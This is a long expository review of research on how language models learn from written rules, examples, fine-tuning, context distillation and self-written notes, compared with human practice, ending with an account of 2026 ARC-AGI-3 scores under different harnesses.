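A person who adds up columns of figures all week usually gets better at it, but the models without written reasoning got worse as they repeated the same small task. They had no feedback and their weights did not change, so the repetition lacked the parts of practice that would allow learning. The result also shows that keeping earlier attempts in the context can do harm if nobody marks the mistakes.

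The formula also leaves out the correction of errors. A model that rechecks the name on the account before it sends the money can correct an earlier slip, and a harness can force it to recheck. If the checks are effective, the model can complete a long task without getting every step right the first time.

The models in this experiment failed even though their instructions were complete, so failure on a long task doesn't by itself show that the instructions lacked tacit knowledge that only practice can supply. Practice could reduce such slips, as it does when people move from Fitts's cognitive stage to the associative one, but it would make execution more reliable without adding to what the learner knows.

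### Stating the right action and taking another

The knowing-doing gap is odder than a slip in a long sum, because the model works out the right action and then, a moment later, takes a different one. Schmied and colleagues measured it in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) using a game with several buttons, each of which pays out a random reward with its own average. A player who always presses the button that has paid best so far may never discover a better one. A standard rule called *upper confidence bound* avoids this by adding a bonus for buttons the player has rarely tried. In one common form, the score of a button is:

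average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose a player has pressed red 20 times for an average of 1.0 and blue once for 0.8. Red scores 1.0 + 0.55 = 1.55, and blue scores 0.8 + 2.47 = 3.27. The rule therefore selects blue, although red has the higher average.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 27 billion weights, to write out the steps of this kind of rule, calculate the scores and then act. The written reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, the model chose the best action only 21 per cent of the time and the *greedy* action, the one that looked best on rewards so far, 58 per cent of the time. It had found the rule and applied it correctly in writing, but then seems to have acted out of habit.

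Schmied and colleagues then gave smaller versions of Gemma 2 practice by reinforcement learning. The models wrote their own reasoning, chose an action and received a reward, and the algorithm made reasoning that led to high rewards more likely. After this the models tried more of the buttons, though they still explored too little, and lost less reward to bad choices. Schmied and colleagues conclude that practice narrows the knowing-doing gap. The same training also helped at noughts and crosses, where the smallest model's average result against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75 (1 means winning every game). Fine-tuning on the choices of a program that followed the rule also worked well, so a model can close much of the gap by imitation, without making its own attempts.

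This is some of the clearest evidence that practice does something instructions don't. Practice strengthened the link between working out an answer and acting on it, much as it does in people according to Anderson's theory. The evidence does not show that practice taught the models an unwritten part of the rule, because the rule fits on one line and a short program can follow it.

The gap between having a rule and applying it may also depend on the kind of model. In Singh (2026), *Scaffolding the Strategist*, two OpenAI models answered questions about shops that compete on location and price. For three questions that required inferring something hidden, such as a rival's costs, an automatic judge marked separately whether the model identified the right principle and whether it applied it correctly. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length before answering, did both in only one of 135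 answers. Asking it to state its principles, then make predictions, then decide did not help. The same request closed the gap completely for GPT-5-mini, a model trained to reason. But this part of the study had only 27 answers per model for each set of instructions, all to the same three questions.

*Learning to Learn from Context* tested whether a model can practise the general skill of using documents. The researchers took 3,515 public documents and changed the names, numbers and order within them. A model then wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers kept a question only if a second, very large model answered it well with the document and badly without it. They fine-tuned a much smaller model on about 9,600 of the large model's answers, including its reasoning, which raised the small model's score on CL-bench from 13.7 to 22.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning, with a reward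 for each criterion met, then raised it to 24.6, slightly above the large model's score. Without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the small model's score only to 16.9, perhaps because the model initially met too few criteria to get a useful signal.

The small model had not practised on the documents in the test, so it must have become better at acting on new ones. Its score on a separate test of following instructions also rose, from 57.7 to 71.7 per cent after fine-tuning, while its factual knowledge hardly changed. Some of the gain on CL-bench may come from familiarity with that kind of test, since the researchers chose documents to match most of its subject areas. Still, the result supports the third view, on which models follow written instructions well because of earlier practice. It also suggests that a developer could provide much of this practice once, before any shop writes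 its policy. (Training a model on the rules themselves, so that it no longer needs the text, is a separate method with problems of its own.)

### Rules and examples

Most documents contain examples as well as rules, so a model that does well with a document may not be using the rules at all. This issue first came up in a test on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in eastern Indonesia and almost no text on the internet. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters it shared with a correct one. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang.

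Unlike CL-bench, this test included a human learner, who knew no Kalamang, studied the same materials, and scored 51.6 and 57.0. The comparison is fairer than most in this debate because both learners had the same text and no teacher, but one person with an interest in languages is weak evidence about people in general. The following year, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the materials in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as this person.

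In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues tested the book's explanations separately from its translated example sentences. Nearly all the improvement that had seemed to come from reading the rules came from the example sentences. The explanations alone did little, and the same was true for Nepali and Guarani, which the models had seen in training. An ordinary translation program fine-tuned on the example sentences did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

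These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and they do not show that models learn only from examples. Aycock and colleagues found that grammatical information helped with tasks closer to grammar, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed. A grammar book also describes a language for linguists rather than instructing translators. To translate with one, the reader has to find several rules for each sentence, work out how they interact and apply them in the right order, and all four causes of failure can occur in that process. A translated sentence already contains the result of that work. Nobody removed the explanations from the human learner's copy, so we don't know whether that person also relied on the examples.

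Rules can also work better than examples, as they did for the novices who sorted day-old chicks. Rules probably help most when there are few of them and the reader can check them directly. Examples help more when many rules apply at once. In the shop's policy, "Refunds go only to the account holder" works as a rule, but a few sample replies may better convey how to refuse a customer politely.

In *Do Different Prompting Methods Yield a Common Task Representation in Language Models?* (2025), Davidson and colleagues tested whether rules and examples lead to the same internal state in language models. They used a technique that extracts a *function vector*, a list of numbers that stands for a task. For the task of giving opposites, researchers show a model many prompts with examples such as "hot: cold" and "big: small". They identify the attention heads (small units that move information between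 words) that contribute most to the right answer, and add up these heads' average outputs. If they insert this vector into the model while it reads only the word "tall", with no examples or instructions, the model becomes much more likely to answer "short".

Davidson and colleagues also extracted such vectors from written instructions, and these too made models perform the task. But the attention heads that mattered for instructions were only partly the same as those that mattered for examples. Inserting both vectors could work better than inserting either alone, which supports the common practice of giving a model a rule along with a few examples. The tasks were very simple, mostly turning one word into another, and the technique captures only part of what happens in a model.

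Fregni and colleagues' brain scans suggested more overlap in people, but their study compared instructions with trial and error, not with examples. Davidson and colleagues' result still means that "learning from context" is more than one process in a model. A stated rule and examples of someone following it can produce the same answer through partly different processes, and neither changes the model's weights.

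## Whether training generalises as well as reading

Training is the nearest thing a model has to practice, but what it learns this way may not transfer to new questions as well as what a person learns by practice, or as well as what the same model learns by reading. An employee who has handled refunds for six months can use what she learned to answer questions she never practised. For example, if she has learned from return slips that code 47 means a damaged item, she can also write 47 on a new slip when a customer describes a dent.

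### A ranked chain of five names

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, taught people and models the same invented ranking of five famous people by chess skill. The order might be Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley, Kennedy. Learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein". They answered true or false, then found out whether they were right. The two names in a pair always appeared in the same order, so no statement began with Einstein and ended with Lincoln.

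Learners had eight of these statements to learn and a test of forty, which covered every pair in both orders. They had to reverse some facts ("Einstein is worse at chess than Lincoln") and connect others (Lincoln is better than Roosevelt, because he is better than Einstein and Einstein is better than Roosevelt).

The 72 people in the study went through the eight statements twenty times, with breaks for arithmetic. On average they passed 90 per cent accuracy after about ten rounds. Han and McClelland fine-tuned three open models, DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which took about 35 rounds to reach the same level, though this number depends on the training settings. The same models needed no more than two rounds when their weights stayed fixed and the earlier statements and answers were in their context. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far behind current ones.

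On the test, people averaged 90 per cent when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and 86 per cent when it put Presley above Einstein. The fine-tuned models averaged 79 and 73 per cent. They still got the eight original statements right, but did no better than guessing on reversed statements. They did fairly well on the pair at the two ends of the ranking, perhaps because the top name wins every comparison, so a learner can get this pair right without working out the order. With the statements in context, the models did better than after fine-tuning but still worse than people, even when they reasoned in writing first.

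The comparison favours people in some ways. Han and McClelland excluded 18 participants (a quarter of the group) who had not learned the statements well enough, whereas every fine-tuned model had learned them all. The fine-tuned models also seem to have answered immediately, while people could take time to think.

Afterwards, participants described how they had done the task. Of the 54 who remained, 29 said they had kept a single ranking in mind while learning, although nobody had told them to. The others had relied more on separate statements. By the time of the test, 37 were using a ranking. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the rest, especially on connected facts, and took about the same time over every kind of question. The others slowed down when they had to reverse or connect statements. (These are people's own reports, and someone who found the test easy may have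 been more likely to report a ranking.)

Han and McClelland then gave Llama 3.1 70B the finished ranking as one line of text, with the five names in order. It answered almost perfectly and wrote about the same amount of reasoning for every question. When given only the separate statements needed for a question, it scored lower, but still about as well as people, and wrote more when the names were further apart in the ranking. The model could therefore use a ranking but had not made one itself. Newer models trained to reason at length would probably write out the ranking before answering, but they would have to do this again in every new conversation, whereas the people formed the ranking once, while they were learning.

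### Facts that work in only one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (2023) had already reported the failure on reversed facts. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could complete a sentence that began with the name, but they could not supply the name when the sentence began with the film.

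The reason lies in what training rewards. A model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so the Barrington sentence reduces the quantity

−log p(description | name)

whereas the reversed question depends on p(name | description). Probability theory connects the two:

p(name | description) = p(description | name) · p(name) / p(description)

A person who learned that Barrington directed the film, and knew of no other director, would be almost certain of the answer to the reversed question, "Who directed the film?" But a network computes the probability of the film given the name separately from the probability of the name given the film, and a training update that improves one does not necessarily improve the other.

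Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found the same failure in Gemma 3, a newer Google model with 4 billion weights. It scored close to zero on reversed facts after ordinary training. The researchers then trained models to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. After this training, Gemma 3 answered 45 per cent of the reversed celebrity questions correctly, and BERT, an older model designed for filling gaps, answered 86 per cent. When the researchers hid other parts of the sentences but never the name, both models scored zero. A model apparently has to practise producing the name to be able to produce it later.

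Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models had probably stored a fact and its reverse as two separate facts, rather than as one fact they could use in both directions. The network's pattern of activity for a fact was far from the pattern for its reverse, and the researchers found no simple operation that turned one into the other.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to the order of the words in training, not to misunderstanding words like "husband" and "wife". The failure nearly disappears when the training data include both orders. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate of a model with a billion weights from near zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data. Pretraining probably hides the problem for well-known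 facts, since the internet states most of them in many ways, but a shop's list of codes may state each code only once.

### Conclusions from reading and from training

When the facts are in a model's context, the reversal failure largely goes away. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a set of documents or put the same documents in its context. Then they asked it questions that the documents answered only indirectly. They invented the facts, and often the words, so that the model could not know the answers from pretraining.

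With the celebrity sentences in its context, the model got nearly all the reversed questions right. After fine-tuning it got almost none right, although guessing among the four names offered would have got a quarter right. It chose names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the question.

The largest set of documents consisted of 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects, with made-up words in place of the real nouns, verbs and adjectives. The articles might state that gruds are abmes (dogs are mammals) and that abmes are rony (warm-blooded), and the model had to conclude that gruds are rony. The model did better on such conclusions and on reversals when it read articles in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them, even though the context held only about an eighth of the articles. The researchers left out the rest because longer contexts interfered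 with the model's answers.

But the advantage of reading was sometimes small or absent. Some categories appeared in the articles only once, in a sentence about the larger group they belonged to, and questions about them remained hard with either method. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals in these articles, perhaps because other sentences pointed to the same answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings could use that to guess that they are birds. A smaller Gemini model did worse from context than from fine-tuning on some kinds of question. When the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names, the larger model's accuracy from context fell considerably. Models may therefore have trouble reading a policy full of unfamiliar product codes.

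Lampinen and colleagues then used reading to improve training. They had a language model read the training documents and write down what followed from them. It rephrased and reversed single sentences and drew conclusions that connected one document with the rest. A model fine-tuned on the documents and these additions did about as well as the model that had the documents in context, and in many cases better. The additions contained only what the original documents implied, but they made the model predict each conclusion during training. The people who made a ranking from eight statements had done something similar for themselves.

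In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers tested a procedure instead of facts. They invented a way of transforming mathematical expressions. For example, 35^x · sin(x) becomes sin(x) · 35^x + x^35 · meep(x). The model had to work out the rules from examples. With only a few examples, it did better when they were in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them. As the number of examples grew, its results from context hardly changed, while its results from fine-tuning kept improving.

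### Patterns in many examples

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, also found that training makes good use of many examples. They tested 18 open models, with up to 13 billion weights, on invented languages whose sentences are strings of symbols such as digits. In one language, a certain part of the string must be either 3 1 or 1 2 3, and higher-level rules determine how the parts fit together. The models saw up to 1,024 sample strings but were never told the rules.

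To see what a model had learned, the researchers compared the probability it gave to new correct strings with the probability it gave to strings containing one mistake. A score of 0.5 means the model could not tell them apart, and 1 means it always could. After fine-tuning on enough strings (512, for example), every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in context, the average scores of the model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Most models also learned better from fine-tuning when both methods used the same number of strings, though a few did nearly as well from context. On languages with altered rules, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was very similar to the old one.

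This seems to contradict the advantage of reading that Lampinen and colleagues found, but the two studies used different tests. Ghosh and colleagues tested models on new strings from the same language, which follow the pattern practised in training, while Lampinen and colleagues tested them on reversed facts, which require an answer the models never practised giving. The studies are most alike in their tests of patterns in examples, where both found that fine-tuning improves more with additional examples than learning from context does. Both also found that unfamiliar symbols make it harder to learn from context. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, learning from context gave its worst results with symbols that had barely appeared in pretraining, and fine-tuning did much better with them.

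With few examples, the same strings tended to be easy or hard for both methods, but this correlation weakened as the models learned the language. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and people did not take the test. For the shop, the results suggest fine-tuning on old chats to handle routine refunds, which make up most of the work. A rule that changed last week is better placed in the context, because the model may need to combine it with other rules in ways that don't appear in the old chats.

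### Programs that a model has read but never run

A shop could also train a model on the text of its policy. That would certainly teach the model to recite the policy, but predicting the words of a rule is a different task from applying it. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, studied the difference with short computer programs, and used two measures of error:

declarative loss = −log p(text of the program | its name)

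execution loss = −log p(answer | name of the program, input)

Suppose a program called Zibble doubles a number and subtracts 3. The declarative loss falls as the model gets better at writing out the program on request, while the execution loss falls as it gets better at giving the program's output, such as 7 for an input of 5.

The researchers trained the model on the text of 100 of 200 generated programs, along with 30 worked cases of each. These were the practice programs. For the other 100, the test programs, the model trained only on the text, with no examples of them running. The researchers tried two orders of training. In the *proactive* order, the model trained on the texts and worked cases of the practice programs, and then on the texts of the test programs. In the *retroactive* order, it trained on the texts of all the programs before the worked cases of the practice programs. For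 the shop, the proactive order would mean training a model on old policies along with chats that followed them, and then on the new policy alone.

Neither stage of the proactive order achieved much by itself. After both, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, ran the test programs correctly 37 per cent of the time without their text in its context. Before training, it could not run any of them. Reading one program's text helped as much as up to 100 worked examples of that program. This comparison leaves out the 3,000 worked cases used in the first stage, but a developer would need to complete that stage only once.

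The model was still less reliable than when it had the program in its context. It learned well only if the training data introduced each program in many ways, and it learned more from programs in code than from the same instructions in English. In the retroactive order, reinforcement learning worked better than imitating worked cases, because a model that imitated the cases tended to memorise them first.

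Training on text can also correct for lopsided examples. Cook and colleagues invented three ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on examples that mostly used a few common shifts, and it then did worse with other shifts. It performed more evenly across shifts when trained on the ciphers' code, and best when trained on both code and examples.

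*InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of whether models can apply the methods of famous investors, uses Anderson's theory to argue that text alone cannot give a model reliable procedures. Cook and colleagues' results support part of this, since training on the text of the test programs did little without practice on other programs. But once the model had learned in general how a program's text relates to what the program does, it could sometimes learn a new program from reading alone.

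### Training a model to act without its prompt

*Context distillation* trains a model to behave without a text as it behaved with the text in its context. The self-distillation that Patel hopes will let models learn on the job is a form of it. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) traces the method to Askell and colleagues, who used it in 2021 to keep the effect of a long prompt without taking up space in the short contexts of the time.

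To distil its refund policy, the shop would collect customers' messages and have one copy of the model, the student, answer them without the policy. Another copy, the teacher, has the policy in its context. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher calculates how likely it would be to write each possible next word. Training then changes the student's weights to reduce the difference between its probabilities and the teacher's, which researchers often measure as:

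D = Σ p_student(word) · ln( p_student(word) / p_teacher(word) )

Suppose a flatmate asks for a refund and the next word can only be "yes" or "no". The student, without the policy, gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, while the teacher, with the policy, gives it 0.1. D is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If training lowers the student's probability of "yes" to 0.2, D falls to about 0.04. This training doesn't require anyone to mark the answers or write correct ones.

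Older versions trained the student on the teacher's answers. If the student later made a mistake, it had to continue from a partial answer unlike any it had trained on. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore had the student write the answers, as in the refund example. They distilled prompts about medical questions, and notes that models had written about earlier mathematics problems and games of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

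| Model and task | Without the text (%) | With the text in context (%) | After distillation, without the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical questions | 46.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 75.0 | 79.0 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 9.4 | 48.4 | 53.9 |

In each case the student did better than the same model did when given the text. Some of this gain probably came from practice, since each student wrote thousands of answers to similar questions during training. The students' ability to follow unrelated instructions hardly changed.

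Such methods also seem to reduce catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave the teacher a worked example for each question instead of a general prompt. They trained one model on three skills in turn, and it kept the earlier ones as it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model got worse at each skill as soon as it began another. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (November 2026) described a version that can mix the student's way of writing answers with the teacher's. In one experiment, a model trained this way learned more accurately, forgot less and needed less computation than one trained by distillation on the student's own answers.

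What the teacher sees affects how well the learning transfers. Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, trained small models to translate English sentences into formal logic. In one version the teacher saw the correct translation of every sentence, and in another it saw only a short general instruction, for example to use the symbol for "one or the other but not both" where the English means that. Students of the two teachers usually did about equally well on the kind of problem they had trained on, but on sets of problems they had not seen, students whose teacher had the instruction did better in seven of eight comparisons, by 4 to 17 percentage points.

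A rule about symbols applies to any sentence, unlike a correct translation, which applies only to the sentence it translates. But the researchers wrote the instructions after looking at the students' mistakes, and they chose sets of problems that follow the same formatting rules. The result is good evidence that a rule aimed at known mistakes can transfer better than examples when it is trained into the weights, but not that any written policy would.

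Training can also help a model that is too weak to use written instructions directly. In *From Execution to Capability* (2026), a model wrote general procedures for scientific programming based on a smaller model's successes and failures. With the procedures in context, an open model with 27 billion weights solved more problems, but the smaller model, with 9 billion, solved 7 of 80 with or without them. The researchers then had the larger model write solutions with the procedures in context, and trained the smaller one on these solutions alone. It then solved 16 of the 80, compared with 11 after similar training on solutions written without the procedures. However, the researchers had used many of these problems to develop the method, and on 30 that they had not used, the procedures led to only one more correct solution.

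### How this compares with proceduralisation in people

In both methods, as in proceduralisation in people, the learner starts with a written rule and ends up acting without consulting it. In Programming by Backprop, the learner never practises the new procedure. People can similarly read a few simple rules and then follow them from memory, and they do so more reliably than the models ran programs they had only read.

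Context distillation is closer to how the employee learns. She answers a customer from habit, looks up the rule, sees that she should have refused, and answers differently next time. Similarly, the student model makes its own attempts without seeing the policy, and a slower version of the same model that can see the policy corrects them. Because the policy is hidden, the student makes enough errors to learn from. Russin and colleagues' work suggests it might make too few if it could always see the policy.

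But in this form the student learns nothing from results. If the teacher takes "account holder" to include anyone with the order number, distillation will build that mistake into the student's weights. The employee's manager can tell her about such a mistake. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) added similar feedback by showing the teacher a separate model's comments on each step of the student's attempt. The student did 16 percentage points better than one that learned only whether its answers were right, and 5 points better than one whose teacher saw a model solution. Comments on the student's own steps helped most because they changed only the parts where the reasoning had gone wrong.

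A distilled model may do worse if it is given the original text again, whereas an employee who no longer needs a policy can still open it for a rare case. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task. In 8 of them, the original text lowered the student's accuracy, and it even changed answers that had been right without it. Training had shaped only how the student behaves without the text, so nothing kept its behaviour with the text stable. An additional training penalty for answering differently with and without the text reduced the harm in 12 of the 14 combinations. The drift in the cursor experiment was a somewhat similar problem in people, though the causes may be quite different.

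Practice makes people faster at using a fact in the direction they practised, which resembles the reversal failure. But they usually also keep the original fact and can work out the other direction from it. A fine-tuned model may have only the practised direction. It could recover the fact from a document in its context, unless training has made it worse at using the document.

Amnesia and Huntington's disease suggest that people store facts and skills in partly separate systems, and a model's weights show signs of a similar division. In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to memorise random sequences and to search through maps of connected points by a fixed procedure. The weights used in attention were best at learning a new procedure, while the layers between the attention steps were best at storing new sequences. The division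 was incomplete, because the network also needed attention to retrieve the sequences stored in those layers.

How much a small pretrained model forgot depended heavily on which weights Peng and colleagues trained. When they trained only the weights that produce attention's queries and keys, the model learned to work out the results of computer code about as well as when they trained all its weights, or better. It also kept 67 per cent of its ability to answer factual questions, compared with less than 5 per cent when they trained all the weights.

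## Whether written notes can carry experience

Patel's saxophone comparison implies that a model's notes cannot replace the attempts behind them, while supporters of memory files expect good notes to be enough. To test which view is right, researchers need a model whose weights stay fixed and a task nobody has explained to it, so that it has to find things out by trying.

### Games without instructions

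The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests that compare how people and AI systems learn, released a test of this kind in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. It is as if the shop gave its new employee no policy and left her to work out the rules from which refunds went through. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game unlike existing games and the others in the set. Each game's first level is easy enough to show how the game works, and later levels combine what the player discovered earlier.

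The score depends on how many actions the model needs to complete each level, compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score, so this measures sample efficiency in actions, not in computation. To limit costs, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the median number of human actions on a level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. A model can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline on a level, but its score for a whole game cannot exceed 100 per cent.

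ARC Prize sets the baseline using people who are playing each game for the first time. For each level, it ranks the players who completed it from fewest actions to most and uses the upper median, which is third place if four or five people completed the level. The ranking excludes people who got stuck, so the baseline represents a typical successful player rather than a typical person.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public and gives results for 342 attempts at the 25 public games. Players finished the game in 145 of these attempts (42 per cent). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*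 (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

The baseline was originally the second-best player's performance. ARC Prize changed it to the median soon after launch because a player who made one lucky early choice could set a standard that good reasoning could not match. It added the bonus for beating the baseline at the same time. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they explain almost none of what happened next.

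### Scores from March to December 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models on the games that ARC Prize keeps private, at 0.5 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 per cent. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their replays and the models' reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often understood the local effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. They also abandoned correct hypotheses or kept wrong ones.

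GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra followed at the start of September, and ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long, a step developers call *compaction*. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its maximum reasoning effort scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter.

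Other scores for Astra have also been published. ARC Prize's highest was 99.9 per cent, with the adapter at a lower effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6 per cent in a draft for the press and 99.99 in the published version. François Chollet, who designed the test, gave 66 per cent for the Standard harness in a post, but the foundation's published table has 62.7. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose in two months from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7.

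The foundation released its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with its reasoning preserved, the first model to do so, and 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness. The table below sets these beside the other models for which both scores are available. (ARC Prize's list does not say which harness produced the 97.7 for Claude Fable 5.2, but it was presumably the adapter.)

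| Model | Keeping only notes it chose (%) | Earlier reasoning preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The four models score nearly the same when their reasoning is preserved. When they depend on their own notes, their scores differ by more than 30 points, and Fable 5.2 overtakes GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that writing useful notes is a separate ability. It also seems to be improving quickly. The best score with notes rose from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent in about nine months, although better reasoning on each move must account for part of that increase.

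### Chosen notes against preserved reasoning

Models like Astra write out private reasoning before they act. Suppose a game has a key that turns a shape, but only when the shape touches a wall. The model considers three explanations, tests two and rejects both, then writes a note that the key turns shapes near walls. If only the note carries over to the next move, the model has the rule but not its reasons for rejecting the alternatives. If something surprising happens, it may use actions to test them again, much as Claude Code undid Patel's optimisation.

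Neither harness changed Astra's weights, so the 36-point difference must come from what the model had in its context. This is strong evidence that a very capable model leaves out a good deal that it later needs when it chooses what to put in its notes. But the harnesses also differed in other ways, so the notes may not account for all 36 points.

One difference is the record of moves. In July, OpenAI described how the official harness discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so a model in a long game could no longer see its early moves, their results or its thoughts about them. If ARC Prize's Standard harness still did this in September, part of Astra's loss came from missing observations. The adapter was also more familiar to Astra, because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. The Standard harness did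 not match that training. A model with more practice at writing notes for itself might lose less, as Fable 5.2 did.

In TNW, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", which also makes the preserved reasoning look less important. A model that writes little or no private reasoning has little to preserve, so the advantage in that run probably came mostly from a fuller record of the game and from the summaries.

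Extra thinking could partly make up for poor memory. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum, while the cost of the whole test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model wasted fewer moves. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4 per cent at every setting from medium upwards, for less than $20,000. OpenAI had already noticed the likely reason for the difference in GPT-5.6 Sol. When that model could not see its earlier reasoning, it had to work out the game again before every action. On the public games, retained reasoning and compaction together raised its score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much as it had without them.

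ARC Prize told The Decoder that it withheld these features so it could compare models from different companies under the same conditions (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). It now publishes both scores.

The adapter's success counts against Patel's strongest claim. Astra learned each game by trying things, and it carried what it learned to its next move through its context, which held its earlier reasoning, summaries and a record of its moves. These are also records of experience, but much fuller than the notes a model chooses to write. The comparison supports the narrower claim that short notes lose much of what a model learns from an attempt.

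Outsiders cannread the reasoning preserved in the fuller record, which makes its mistakes harder to correct. A manager at the shop could find and fix a mistaken belief about account holders in a page of notes, but not in this record.

### Rules that models write for themselves

Astra wrote down what it learned from its moves as logical rules for each game, in its own compact shorthand, and used the rules to track the situation and plan. This was the reverse of proceduralisation, because Astra went from attempts to stated rules. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. That figure must refer to runs with the adapter, because a model that did so well on nearly every level could not have scored as low as 62.7 per cent overall.

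These games suit that approach. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, the goals are fixed, and the designers kept the controls simple so that the difficulty would lie in the reasoning. ARC Prize says that the test doesn't represent the complexity of the real world. No comparably short rule would let a video editor predict which jokes an audience will like.

Earlier practice may also have helped Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company can generate many similar puzzles and train a model on them, and says this probably happened with the two previous versions of the test. The foundation now keeps 110 of the 135 games private and designs them to differ from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out. If Astra had practised on similar games, it was more like the clarinettist who reads notes on the saxophone than the child who has never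 played.

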